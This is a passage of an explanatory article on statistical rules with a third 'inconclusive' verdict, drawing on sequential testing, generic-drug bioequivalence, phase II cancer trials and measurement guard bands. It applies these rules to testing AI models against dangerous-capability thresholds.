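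To estimate the length of the test, Wald used the fact that the expected final value of $\ln\Lambda$ equals the expected number of trials times the average change per trial. Ignoring the overshoot at the boundaries, the final value is $+\ln 19$ or $-\ln 19$, which is 2.944 either way. At a true rate of 5%, the average change is $0.05\ln 3+0.95\ln(0.85/0.95)=-0.0507$, and the test ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time. So

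$$E[N]\approx\frac{0.95\times(-2.944)+0.05\times 2.944}{-0.0507}\approx 52$$

The same calculation works for other true rates, given the chance of ending at each boundary. At a true rate of 10%, Wald's formula gives about a 39% chance of a pass. The figures in the last column below come from tracking the success counts through the test, so they include the overshoot.

| True rate | Average change in $\ln\Lambda$ per trial | Expected trials, Wald's approximation | Expected trials, with overshoot |
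|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.051 | 52 | about 55 |
| 10% | +0.010 | 68 | about 79 |
| 15% | +0.070 | 38 | about 43 |

All three averages are below the 93 trials of the fixed test, and a model that never succeeds at the task passes after 27. No other test with error rates at least as low has a smaller expected number of trials at either edge of the zone. Lecture notes from MIT present this theorem, whose proof began with Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz.

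The theorem does not cover rates inside the zone, where the test takes longest. If the developer lowers both error rates to 0.1%, Wald's approximation gives a worst-case average of about 390 trials, which occurs when the true rate is near 9%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need only about 316.

### "Continue" as a temporary third outcome

Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* describes each stage of a sequential test as a three-way decision to accept, reject or continue. "Continue" resembles an inconclusive verdict, but it only leads to another trial, so the developer never has to act on it. Coleman treats it as postponing the decision, with the tester weighing the cost of each observation against the losses from a wrong verdict. Without a limit on the number of trials, Wald's test eventually returns a pass or a fail for any true rate, including one exactly at the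 threshold. The sequential test in AgentAssay works on the same principle.

The wait for a decision can be long. At a true rate of 10%, about 28% of tests would still be running after 93 trials, when the fixed test would have finished. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), warns that the count may stay for a long time between the acceptance and rejection lines, in what it calls the "indecision zone". This is most likely when the true rate is close to the slope of the lines, which is 9.2% in the running example.

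A real test therefore needs a cap. The ISO standard fixes the maximum number of items before inspection begins. If inspection reaches that maximum without a decision, a preset acceptance number determines whether the result is acceptance or rejection, so the plan still has only two final outcomes. Adding a cap to an ordinary sequential plan changes its error rates, so the standard includes the cap when calculating them. It also forbids inspectors to switch to another type of plan partway through, because the results so far might influence the choice.

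A developer could instead stop at the cap and report "inconclusive" as the final result. This cannot increase either error rate, since some tests that would have ended in a wrong verdict now end without one. But Wald's test still would not control errors at the 10% threshold, because its boundaries come from the 5% and 15% edges. With a cap of 93 trials, a model at exactly 10% would pass about 28% of the time, fail about 44% and get an inconclusive result about 28%. The 200-trial rule passes such a model 3.2% of the time.

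According to ISO, sequential plans can reduce the number of items inspected by up to 85% for batches of very good quality, compared with 37% for double sampling. ISO considers them suitable only when inspecting each item is costly relative to the overheads. If each test takes a long time and many items could be tested at once, a sequential plan takes much longer than a fixed one. Developers can often run AI trials in parallel, so a sequential plan may reduce their computing costs but take days longer. One compromise is to test in batches, which means running some extra trials after the evidence is already sufficient.

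All these calculations also assume that trials are independent. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British listing of the same standard, states this assumption for defects. Independence matters more in a test that can stop early. If a broken tool makes the model fail 27 times in a row, Wald's test immediately passes the model.

### Younes's undecided answer

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical description of a system to determine whether the system meets a requirement with at least a given probability, for example whether a network delivers a message on time in at least 99% of cases. One approach is to simulate the system many times and apply a statistical test to the results. Younes (2006), in *Error control for probabilistic model checking*, pointed out that earlier statistical methods could limit the probability of error only outside an indifference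 region. His method limits it everywhere by sometimes answering "undecided", and also limits how often it gives that answer when the true probability is outside the region.

Running two of Wald's tests on the same trials gives a rule with these properties. A *pass test* compares 5% with 10%, and a *fail test* compares 10% with 15%. The model passes if the pass test favours 5% and fails if the fail test favours 15%. If both tests favour 10%, the result is inconclusive.

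With each test at 5% error, the combined rule gives three guarantees, subject to the same small approximation as before. A model at or above 10% passes at most 5% of the time, because it passes only if the pass test wrongly favours 5%. A model at or below 10% fails at most 5% of the time. A model outside the zone (at most 5%, or at least 15%) gets an undecided result at most 5% of the time.

In the two-outcome rule, the indifference zone marked the true rates at which the developer gave up control of errors. The three-outcome rule controls errors at every true rate, and the zone now marks the rates at which the developer accepts that the test may be inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 12% passes at most 5% of the time instead of 20%.

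An undecided result from this rule is also more informative than an inconclusive result from a small test. It requires evidence against both 5% and 15%, so it suggests that the true rate is near the threshold. Ten trials are too few to produce this result. The 200-trial rule, by contrast, gives no verdict for one in five models whose true rate is 5%.

The price is a much longer test, because telling 5% from 10% is harder than telling 5% from 15%. Wald's approximation gives these averages:

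| True rate | One test, 5% against 15% | Two tests, with "undecided" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | about 160 |
| 10% | 68 | at least 240 |
| 15% | 38 | about 220 |

The number of trials increases by a factor of three to six. For a test of fixed size, the normal approximation gives a similar increase. It takes about 290 trials to pass 95% of models at 5% and about 470 to fail 95% of models at 15%, compared with 90 for the two-outcome rule. The fail test needs more trials than the pass test because success counts vary more at 15% than at 5%.

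### A firm verdict without a guarantee

The main objection to using a zone with only two verdicts is that readers are likely to misread a pass. A pass means only that the model met a standard that a model with a true rate of 15% would meet 5% of the time. But a reader who sees "pass" and the 10% threshold in a test report would naturally conclude that the test has shown the true rate to be below 10%.

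Defenders of the zone can reply that every finite test is unreliable over some range of true rates, and that specifying the range in advance is better than ignoring it. This is a good reply to anyone who simply compares the observed rate with the threshold. Developers also need such a range to decide how many trials to run, whichever kind of rule they use.

Despite this reply, a false pass can still do harm, depending on the zone's upper edge. If the developer chose 10% as a cautious figure and would be comfortable releasing a model at 15%, passing a model at 12% does no harm, and the report should give 15% as the real safety limit. If serious harm becomes possible at 10%, there is no reason to be indifferent between 10% and 15%, and a wide zone would let the developer relax the limit without announcing the change.

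One remedy is to move the whole zone below the threshold, for instance to between 5% and 10%. A two-outcome rule then passes models with a true rate of 10% or more at most 5% of the time. A fixed test needs about 290 trials for this instead of 90, and safe models near the limit would often fail, about 70% of the time at a true rate of 8%. A fail also no longer shows that the true rate is above 10%.

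Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, took this approach for machines that sometimes return an unsafe result. They set a minimum share of safe results, which is restated here as a maximum share of unsafe results. Suppose that limit is 10% and the zone runs from 5% to 10%. Their rule discards a machine once its results are at least 20 times as likely at an unsafe rate of 10% as at 5%. They proved that the rule eventually discards every machine at or above the limit, with probability one, and keeps at least 95% of those at 5% or below. They accept that it discards some safe machines in return. By Wald's approximation, the rule takes about 145 trials on average to discard a machine exactly at the limit.

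That guarantee relies on testing that never ends, because the rule has no passing boundary. A machine that has not been discarded after 500 trials has not passed, and could still be discarded later. Such a rule suits a system that people can monitor and withdraw during use, but a developer who must decide on a release date needs a rule that also has a passing boundary.

The choice between a zone below the limit and an explicit third verdict depends on whether a fail and an inconclusive result lead to different actions. If the developer would withhold the model in both cases, a two-outcome rule with its zone below 10% protects equally well against false passes and needs no trials for a fail test. If a fail would trigger a more drastic step, such as retraining the model or reporting it to a regulator, the two-outcome rule is less suitable because it would fail 70% of models with a true rate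 of 8%, which is under the limit. A rule like Younes's would fail at most 5% of them.

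## How does bioequivalence testing treat a study that settles nothing?

A generic drug contains the same active substance as an existing drug. Its maker has to show *bioequivalence* instead of repeating the original's clinical trials. Bioequivalence means that the body absorbs the substance from both products at nearly the same speed and to nearly the same extent. The threshold test for it has two limits, because a generic can deliver too little or too much of the drug.

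In the usual study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original in random order, with a gap long enough for the first dose to clear. Researchers measure the drug in the volunteers' blood and calculate its peak concentration and total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average (a geometric mean) by the original's, so a ratio of 100% means no difference. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Investigation of Bioequivalence* (2010) sets the limits at 80.00% and 125.00%. These are equally far from 100% on a logarithmic scale, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

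In the terms used so far, "bioequivalent" is a pass and "bioinequivalent" is a fail. But the industry calls any study that did not show bioequivalence a "failed study", so the phrase also covers inconclusive results.

### The two one-sided tests

Regulators use a procedure that the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987. It starts from the assumption that the products are *not* equivalent and runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a true ratio of 80% or less, and the other whether they rule out 125% or more. The generic passes only if both succeed. With observed ratio $\hat R$ and standard error $SE$ on the logarithmic scale, the conditions are

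$$\frac{\ln\hat R-\ln 0.80}{SE}\ge t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln 1.25-\ln\hat R}{SE}\ge t$$

where $t$ is the value that a t-distributed variable exceeds 5% of the time, about 1.7 for a typical study. Rearranging them gives

$$\ln\hat R-t\,SE\ \ge\ \ln 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\hat R+t\,SE\ \le\ \ln 1.25$$

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so running both tests is the same as checking that the whole interval lies between the limits. The European guideline and *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), an international guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted, both state the rule in terms of the interval. As with the paired tests described earlier, two tests, each at 5%, correspond to a 90% interval, not a 95% one.

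Because the procedure starts by assuming that the two products differ, a generic cannot pass merely because a small or noisy study failed to find a difference. A generic can, however, pass even when the data show that it differs from the original. *Bioequivalence evaluation of two cariprazine hard capsule formulations* (Rezk, Badr and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic version of an antipsychotic with the brand-name capsule. The interval for total exposure to the drug, as a percentage of the brand's, ran from 88.86% to 97.02%. The generic delivered slightly less of the drug, and the difference was statistically significant but well within the limits.

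### Three places for the interval

According to Certara's *Classical intervals*, standard software for these studies reports that the products are equivalent if the interval is inside the limits and inequivalent if it is completely outside them. An interval in any other position, such as across one limit, shows neither equivalence nor inequivalence.

The table has one example of each. The first is the peak concentration in the cariprazine study. The second comes from a specialist forum, where a user called unique_one (2014) asked for advice about total exposure in a failed study. The third is hypothetical, with the same number of volunteers and the same variability as the cariprazine study.

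| Product | Volunteers | Ratio at the middle of the interval | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cariprazine generic | 29 | 91.9% | 85.1% to 99.3% | bioequivalent |
| Forum user's generic | 28 | 114.2% | 98.4% to 132.5% | inconclusive |
| Hypothetical generic | 29 | 140% | 129.6% to 151.3% | bioinequivalent |

For a crossover study with $n$ volunteers, the standard error is approximately $s\sqrt{2/n}$, where $s$ measures how much the same person's result varies from one dose to the next. In the cariprazine study, $s$ was about 0.173, which gives a standard error of 0.0455. The two test statistics are 3.1 and 6.8, both above the required 1.7.

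The forum user's generic might be equivalent, since most of the interval lies inside the limits, or it might deliver 30% too much. (The user gave the observed ratio as 112.2%, which does not quite match the interval. The calculations here use the interval.)

A larger study can resolve this kind of doubt because the standard error shrinks as $n$ grows. *Pharmacokinetics and Bioequivalence of Rasagiline Tablets in Chinese Healthy Subjects* reports that when volunteers took the drug after a meal, the peak concentration varied by about 53% within the same person. With 71 volunteers in this comparison, the observed ratio was 102.9% and the interval was 89.5% to 118.2%, so the generic passed. With 36 volunteers, the number in the same study's fasting comparison, the same ratio and variability would have given an interval of 84.4% to 125.4%. That result would have been inconclusive, even though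 the observed ratio was close to 100%.

The operating characteristic looks much like that of the 200-trial rule, with a second limit added. These approximate figures are for a single measure in a study with 36 volunteers and a within-person variability of 20%:

| True ratio | Bioequivalent | Inconclusive | Bioinequivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
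| 80% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 61% | 39% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

### The applicant pays for precision

For approval, an inconclusive study counts the same as a failed one, because the company has to demonstrate equivalence. The 5% error level protects patients by limiting the chance that a generic outside the limits passes. The company bears the opposite risk, that a good generic fails because the study was too small, and can reduce it by paying for more volunteers.

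That can be expensive, since here too doubling the precision takes four times the sample, as Schütz (2020) notes in *Pilot Studies*. If variability were as high as rasagiline's after a meal, a study of 28 or fewer volunteers could not pass, because the confidence interval would cross a limit even if the observed ratio were exactly 100%.

If a drug's peak concentration varies by more than 30% within the same person, the European Medicines Agency allows wider limits for that measure, as wide as 69.84% to 143.19%. The company must request this in advance and give clinical reasons why a larger difference would not matter. The observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%, and the limits for total exposure do not change. Widening the limits makes equivalence easier to prove by accepting larger true differences, which is defensible only if those differences are harmless. For a dangerous capability,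 the equivalent would be to permit a higher success rate for models that are harder to measure.

Drug assessors sometimes use "undecided" to mean that they do not trust a trial, rather than that its result is statistically inconclusive. Althunian, Alzenaidy and colleagues (2024), in *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia*, reviewed 590 trials that the Saudi regulator had assessed since 2017. In each report, the assessors concluded that the trial demonstrated equivalence, that it did not, or that they could not decide because of concerns about its design or conduct. A well-run trial whose confidence interval crosses an equivalence limit would be classed as not demonstrating equivalence.

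Of the 590 trials, 521 demonstrated equivalence and 69 were rejected. The review gives reasons for 51 of the rejections. Only ten of those trials failed to show equivalence, while 21 or 23 (the paper gives both figures) had problems with the study centre, such as missing accreditation or a suspension. Althunian and colleagues do not say how many of the ten were inconclusive and how many showed a real difference, presumably because the trials were rejected either way.

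The 88% success rate is weak evidence of how often generics pass at the first attempt, because it covers only trials that companies chose to submit in support of an application. A company whose product does badly in an early study may never apply.

### Repeat the study or change the product

The distinction between inconclusive and inequivalent affects what the company does next. If the whole interval lies outside the limits, testing more volunteers will only confirm the problem, and the company has to reformulate the product or abandon it. If the interval crosses a limit, a larger study might succeed.

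Another forum member, ElMaestro, replied in unique_one's thread that nobody could tell whether the product was equivalent. The company should reformulate if it believed the product was not equivalent. If it believed the product was equivalent but the observed ratio was accurate, it might still have to reformulate, because it might be unable to afford a large enough study.

Suppose the true ratio is 114.2%, the middle of the first study's interval. A repeat study with about 75 volunteers would bring the upper end down to 125% if the observed ratio were the same. But the observed ratio would be higher about half the time, so the study would have only about a 50% chance of passing. An 80% chance would take about 160 volunteers, nearly six times the original 28. If the true ratio is 105%, about 50 volunteers would be enough for an 80% chance. The first study's data are compatible with both ratios,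 so the company needs other evidence to choose between them, such as laboratory tests of how quickly the tablets dissolve.

### Two-stage designs

Since 2010 the European regulator has allowed companies to plan for an inconclusive result. A company can test one group of volunteers and, if the results do not show equivalence, recruit a second group and analyse both together. The generic drug industry's European trade body welcomed the option because it would make the fullest use of the data (EGA, 2016).

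Testing twice with the ordinary 90% interval would raise the error rate. If the second analysis covers twice as much data as the first, a product exactly at a limit would pass one of the two about 8% of the time. The guideline therefore requires stricter levels, such as 94.12% intervals at both analyses. This means running each one-sided test at 2.94%, which brings the overall error rate back to just under 5%. Companies may divide the error between the stages differently, but they must fix the levels beforehand. García-Arieta and Gordon, in a paper on the European requirements quoted in the forum post *Piece of paper…*, add that a company may not analyse the second group separately. Otherwise it could discard a disappointing first stage.

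The best-known versions come from Diane Potvin and colleagues. In their "Method B", testing stops if the product passes the first stage at the 2.94% level. If it does not pass, the company calculates the study's power, which is the chance that a study of that size would show equivalence, using the observed variability and an assumed true ratio of 95%. If the power was at least 80%, the product fails, because a good generic would probably have passed. If it was lower, the company calculates how many more volunteers it needs and runs the second stage. The power check helps distinguish a study that was too small from a product that is probably too different, but it cannot do so with certainty.

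The cariprazine study had a two-stage design but needed only the first stage. Rezk and colleagues had found no published figures for the drug's variability, so it was hard to choose the number of volunteers. They started with 30 and planned to add more if the first stage did not show bioequivalence. They reported ordinary 90% intervals for that stage. A 94.12% interval for peak concentration would have run from roughly 84% to 101%, so the generic would also have passed at the stricter level.

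Without a plan for early analysis, a study can pass partway through and then miss the limit at the end. On the forum, Samaya B (2014) described a trial that looked at its data after 28 volunteers, half the total. The interval for peak concentration was 80.88% to 95.13%, a pass by the usual rule. The trial continued, and the final interval was 79.89% to 89.00%, just below the lower limit of 80%. Other forum members asked whether the early analysis had been planned, with the error level corrected. With a 94.12% interval, the early result would not have passed, because its lower end would have been just under 80%.

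Companies rarely use two-stage designs, despite their apparent advantages. Kaza, Sokolovskyi and Rudzki (2020), in *10th Anniversary of a Two-Stage Design in Bioequivalence*, found only two such studies reported on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in the decade after the European decision, far fewer than the papers published on the statistics. The registry probably misses some studies. The cariprazine team, for instance, registered its study seven months after finishing it. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even with some undercounting.

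Kaza and colleagues suggest that companies lack practical guidance and see two-stage designs as complicated and risky, and they also point to regulators' scepticism. Potvin's team used simulations to check that the error rate stays near 5% when the size of the second stage depends on the first, and European regulators have been less willing than American and Canadian ones to accept such evidence. A lecture by the consultancy BEBAC (2016) describes a study that used Potvin's "Method C", which allows the ordinary 90% interval if the first stage had enough power. The product passed at the first stage, but the Dutch regulator objected that the company should have chosen its intervals in advance, without looking at the power. Such cases give companies good reason to prefer a single large study.

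Koenig, Wolfsegger and colleagues (2015) tried to meet the objection in *Adaptive two-stage bioequivalence trials with early stopping and sample size re-estimation*. They proposed combining separate p-values from the two stages, a method mathematically proven to keep the error rate within its limit. M13A leaves adaptive designs to a later guideline in the series. For ordinary studies, it allows a company to add volunteers only before the company has seen any blood results.

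### Reporting the studies that failed

A company could also run several studies and submit only one that passed. If a product is exactly at a limit, each study has a 5% chance of passing it, so five studies would have a 23% chance of producing at least one pass. The regulator can judge the successful study properly only if it knows about the others.

In 2009 the FDA adopted a rule that requires applicants to submit all the bioequivalence studies they have conducted on the formulation they want approved, including those that did not show equivalence. Before then, companies typically submitted only the successful ones. According to Citeline's *Failed ANDA Bioequivalence Studies Haven't Impacted Review Decisions, FDA Says*, an FDA official told an industry meeting that failed studies had not been a factor in approvals. That could mean the failures had harmless explanations, such as too few volunteers,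 or that reviewers gave them little weight.

Under M13A, applicants should list all relevant studies, whatever their outcome, and submit full reports on those that support the application and summaries of the rest. The stricter European guideline requires full reports on all relevant studies except pilot studies.

The two guidelines also differ on what to do when studies conflict. M13A places regulatory decisions outside its scope. The European Medicines Agency says that "the body of evidence must be considered as a whole" and that a company cannot ignore unsuccessful studies because another succeeded. The company must discuss all the results and may add a combined analysis.

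However, the agency does not accept a combined analysis if none of the studies showed equivalence on its own. Judging by the rasagiline figures, two inconclusive studies of 36 volunteers might well be conclusive together, so this rule can reject a good generic even when the data are adequate. The agency probably accepts this because a company could otherwise keep adding studies until the combined data showed equivalence, without ever correcting the error level. A company that wants to combine its data can plan a two-stage study and accept the correction.

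### Equivalence tests for harmful uplift

Researchers have begun to propose the same method for AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm compared with tools they already have, such as a search engine. Like bioequivalence, their measure is a ratio:

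$$U=\frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

They recommend that researchers follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". A claim of safety would then need evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

Suppose that 3 of 30 people complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task without the model, and 6 of 30 complete it with the model. The observed uplift, the ratio of the two success rates, is 2, and the difference is far from statistically significant. But the 90% interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the study cannot rule out that the model makes people five times as likely to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern. If that is the limit, the result is inconclusive. With 50 people in each group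 and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 4.6, and the study would pass.

They also recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Together, the two recommendations nearly eliminate inconclusive results. If a study has 95% power to detect an uplift of 5 and is as precise as planned, any result too low to be significant also has a 95% upper bound below 5. Every study then shows that the uplift is above 1, below 5 or both. This creates an indifference zone from 1 to 5, with the usual drawback that a significant result no longer shows that the model has crossed the limit.

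The ratio is a weak point in the proposal. An uplift of 4 could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, which are very different dangers. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. That is reasonable when the task is impossible without help, but in a small study the success rate without the model may just be low, and nobody happened to succeed.

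### From two limits to one

A capability threshold has only an upper limit, because being bad at breaking into computer networks never counts against a model. To pass a model, the developer therefore needs only one of Schuirmann's two tests, which is the same as the pass test in the 200-trial rule. An uplift study should also use only the upper end of the interval. Otherwise, a model that made attackers much *less* successful might not pass, because its result could fall below the lower limit.

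The burden of proof carries over to AI more directly, but it gives developers a weaker incentive to test carefully. In a bioequivalence study, careless measurement usually hurts the company because extra noise widens the interval. In a capability test, poor prompting lowers the success rate and makes a pass more likely. A rule that makes the developer responsible for precision will therefore encourage more trials but not better ones.

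Regulators also set the limits for drug companies, and these are the same for every applicant unless a special category applies. AI has no such settled limit. In the uplift example, a developer who saw the interval of 0.7 to 5.9 could then choose a limit of 6 and turn the inconclusive result into a pass.

The greatest difference may be how easily an AI developer can alter the product. Reformulating a drug takes time, and the new version generally needs a new study. An AI developer can retrain a model or add a safeguard and test it again soon afterwards. Suppose the true rate is exactly 10% and the developer makes nine changes that don't affect it, running 200 new trials after each. Under the rule, the model has a 3.2% chance of passing any one test, but about a 28% chance of passing at least one of the ten. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. FDA's M13A says that a company may need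 to correct its error level if it tests several formulations in the hope that any one will pass, and the European guideline asks for summaries of the studies run during the formulation's development. Under similar rules, an AI developer would have to report its tests of earlier versions along with the test that passed.

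## How do clinical trials and measurement standards set the edges of a middle verdict?

Cancer researchers and measurement laboratories both use rules with a middle verdict. Researchers choose its edges and the number of patients when they design a trial, while a laboratory derives the edges from the known uncertainty of its instrument.

A phase II cancer trial is a fairly small study that helps researchers decide whether to test a drug in a large and expensive phase III trial. In the simplest version, every patient takes the drug and the researchers count the responders, the patients whose tumours shrink. The verdict is "go" or "stop". A high response rate is good, unlike a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so "go" corresponds to a pass and "stop" to a fail.

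### Two cut-offs on the number of responders

The researchers first name a poor response rate, at which the drug is not worth pursuing, and a promising one. Sargent, Chan and Goldberg proposed in 2001 that they should then set two cut-offs instead of one. A count at or below the lower cut-off means stop, a count above the upper one means go, and anything in between is inconclusive. Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, set out the four probabilities that this design limits:

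$$\alpha=P(\text{go}\mid\text{poor}),\quad \beta=P(\text{stop}\mid\text{promising}),\quad \lambda=P(\text{inconclusive}\mid\text{poor}),\quad \delta=P(\text{inconclusive}\mid\text{promising})$$

The researchers choose a limit for each and look for the smallest trial that satisfies all four.

*Beyond p-values* (2019) gives an example with a poor rate of 7.5% and a promising rate of 27.5%. The limits are 5% for a wrong go and 10% for a wrong stop, and the trial must correctly stop a poor drug at least 80% of the time and correctly advance a promising one at least 90% of the time. This takes 27 patients. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each verdict:

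| True response rate | Stop (0–3 responders) | Inconclusive (4) | Go (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 86.0% | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| 27.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 90.1% |

Adding the third verdict here lowers the chance of wrongly stopping a promising drug from 9.9% to 3.8%, because the trial no longer stops at four responders. It doesn't reduce the number of patients needed, because a two-outcome trial with the same 27 patients could stop at four responders or fewer and have error rates of 4.8% and 9.9%, within the same limits.

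*Gemcitabine and Irinotecan as First-Line Therapy for Carcinoma of Unknown Primary* (Holtan, Steen and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that used a three-outcome design to distinguish a response rate of 20% from one of 40%. With 37 patients, 10 or fewer responders would have meant "not promising", 11 "inconclusive" and 12 or more "promising". After slow recruitment and severe side effects, the researchers lowered the dose and redesigned the trial for 25 patients, with seven responders as the only inconclusive count. One of 11 patients responded in the first group and two of 15 in the second, so neither inconclusive count was reached.

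### Where the saving comes from

A three-outcome trial can be smaller than a two-outcome trial if the researchers accept a lower chance of a correct verdict. *A Time-to-Event Three-Outcome Design for Randomized Phase II Cancer Trials* (Shan, 2025) shows how much smaller. It extends the method of Sargent and colleagues to trials that compare a new drug with a control treatment by how long patients live before their disease worsens. The result is a *hazard ratio*, the rate at which patients on the new drug worsen or die divided by the rate for the control group. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and Shan's example treats 0.65 as promising. The trial's precision depends on the number of events, meaning patients who have worsened or died.

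Both designs below limit the chance of each wrong verdict to 15%. The numbers of events and the three-outcome cut-offs are Shan's, and the other figures follow from Shan's normal approximation.

| | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Events needed | 93 | 64 |
| Go if the observed ratio is | below 0.807 | below 0.772 |
| Stop if the observed ratio is | above 0.807 | above 0.845 |
| No effect (ratio 1): go / inconclusive / stop | 15% / – / 85% | 15% / 10% / 75% |
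| Halfway (ratio 0.806): go / inconclusive / stop | 50% / – / 50% | 43% / 14% / 43% |
| Promising (ratio 0.65): go / inconclusive / stop | 85% / – / 15% | 75% / 10% / 15% |

With equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the required number of events is

$$d=\frac{4\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{\pi})^2}{(\ln 0.65)^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that a promising drug gets a go, and $z_x$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $x$. Setting $\pi$ at 85% gives 93 events, and setting it at 75% gives 64. A two-outcome trial that wrongly stopped a promising drug 25% of the time would therefore also need only 64 events. The three-outcome design divides that 25% into 15% that stop and 10% that are inconclusive.

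If both trials have 64 events, a two-outcome trial with its cut-off halfway between the two hypotheses would be wrong 19.4% of the time and right 80.6% of the time. Adding the middle verdict would replace more right verdicts than wrong ones with inconclusive results. The share of right verdicts would fall by 5.6 percentage points and the share of wrong verdicts by 4.4.

Sargent and colleagues accepted this because, as Wilson and colleagues report their argument, researchers often override a borderline verdict anyway in light of side effects, cost or other evidence. A middle verdict lets them exercise that judgement openly. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a cancer trial with a "Consider" zone that needed considerably fewer patients than a go/stop design and gave the team some flexibility to weigh several outcomes. Shan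 adds that a three-outcome design prompts researchers to estimate the chance of an inconclusive result before the trial begins, which they can overlook in an underpowered two-outcome trial.

### Storer's design protects the middle

The design by Sargent and colleagues does not limit errors between the two named rates. In Shan's example, a drug halfway between useless and promising gets a firm verdict 86% of the time. That is tolerable if either verdict is acceptable for such a drug, as in a two-outcome rule with an indifference zone.

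Storer's design has the opposite aim of usually giving a middling drug the middle verdict. It adds a third rate, halfway between the poor and promising rates, and limits both the chance of a go and the chance of a stop at that rate. At the other two rates, it counts an inconclusive result as an error. If the halfway rate is the threshold, these guarantees are essentially the same as those of Younes's method.

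This protection requires more data. In Shan's example, limiting all four probabilities to 15% takes about 371 events, four times as many as the two-outcome trial. The halfway drug then gets a go 15% of the time, a stop 15% and an inconclusive result 70%. Researchers can reduce the number of events needed by allowing firm verdicts more often in the middle.

Storer's aim is right for a threshold at which serious harm becomes possible. *Single arm phase II three outcome designs* describes an even closer match, a design by Zhong that has a single minimum response rate. It is the same rule as the one for 200 trials, except that its direction is reversed and it uses two stages.

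### Errors after an inconclusive result

Researchers still have to do something after an inconclusive trial, and Wilson and colleagues count the mistakes they make then. They study pilot trials, small rehearsals that show whether a larger trial is feasible, and call the middle verdict a "pause". If the researchers wrongly go ahead after a pause with probability $\eta$, the full chance of a wrong go is

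$$\alpha_{\text{total}}=\alpha+\eta\lambda$$

and the chance of a wrong stop grows in the same way. In Shan's example, a coin toss after each inconclusive result brings the total error to 15% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. This is slightly worse than the 19.4% of a two-outcome trial with the same 64 events. To match the 15% of the 93-event trial, the researchers would have to decide correctly after every inconclusive result. The apparent saving of 29 events therefore depends on later evidence that somebody has to obtain and pay for.

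Wilson and colleagues conclude that three-outcome designs generally need larger samples once errors in decisions made after a pause are counted. The documentation for their software, *Three-outcome clinical trial design (tout)*, gives an example in which researchers want to know whether 50% or 70% of patients keep to a treatment. The limits are 5% for a wrong go and 20% for a wrong stop, and a rate halfway between the two must lead to a pause at least half the time. The trial needs 66 patients if decisions after a pause are no better than chance, and 46 if 30% to 40% of those decisions are wrong. A two-outcome trial with the same error limits needs 37.

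Researchers can also use a pause to improve the treatment or the trial. If they expect these changes to raise the share of patients who keep to the treatment by one to five percentage points, the software gives a sample size of 100 patients. The sample has to be larger because the rule must work at both ends of that range.

### When two criteria disagree

A middle verdict can also arise when a result meets one requirement and misses another. *Three-Outcome Dual-Criterion Randomized Phase II Clinical Trial Design* (Wang, Chi and Lin, 2025) describes a trial design that compares a new drug with a control and sets two minimum values, one for the difference in response rate between the groups and one for the response rate on the new drug itself. The drug gets a "go" if it reaches both. If the difference is large enough but the drug's own response rate is too low, the result is inconclusive, which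 can happen when the patients differ from those in earlier studies. If the difference is too small, the trial stops.

In the basic version, all the inconclusive results come from trials that would otherwise have led to a go decision. Raising the second minimum reduces wrong go decisions and leaves the chance of a wrong stop unchanged. A drug that narrowly misses the required difference still gets a stop, but Wang and colleagues also describe a version with a middle range for the difference.

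More data cannot always resolve this kind of inconclusive result. A drug may truly be better than a poor control treatment but still not good enough to be useful. In that case, a larger trial would confirm that the drug meets one criterion and fails the other, and the researchers would have to decide which matters more.

### Guard bands

Laboratories face a similar problem when they check whether a product meets a legal or technical limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide by a joint committee of international measurement organisations, gives the example of waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. A laboratory's reading differs from the true concentration. The *standard uncertainty*, $u$, is the standard deviation of the plausible true values around the reading. The *expanded uncertainty*, $U$, is usually $2u$, which gives a probability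 of about 95% that the true value lies within $U$ of the reading.

A *guard band* is the gap between the limit and the reading at which the laboratory changes its verdict. In *guarded acceptance*, the laboratory accepts the water only if the reading is below the limit by at least the width of the band, which protects the public. In *guarded rejection*, it rejects the water only if the reading is above the limit by at least that much, which protects the producer. The police use guarded rejection for speeding tickets. In one of the guide's examples, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure a driver broke the limit should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or more.

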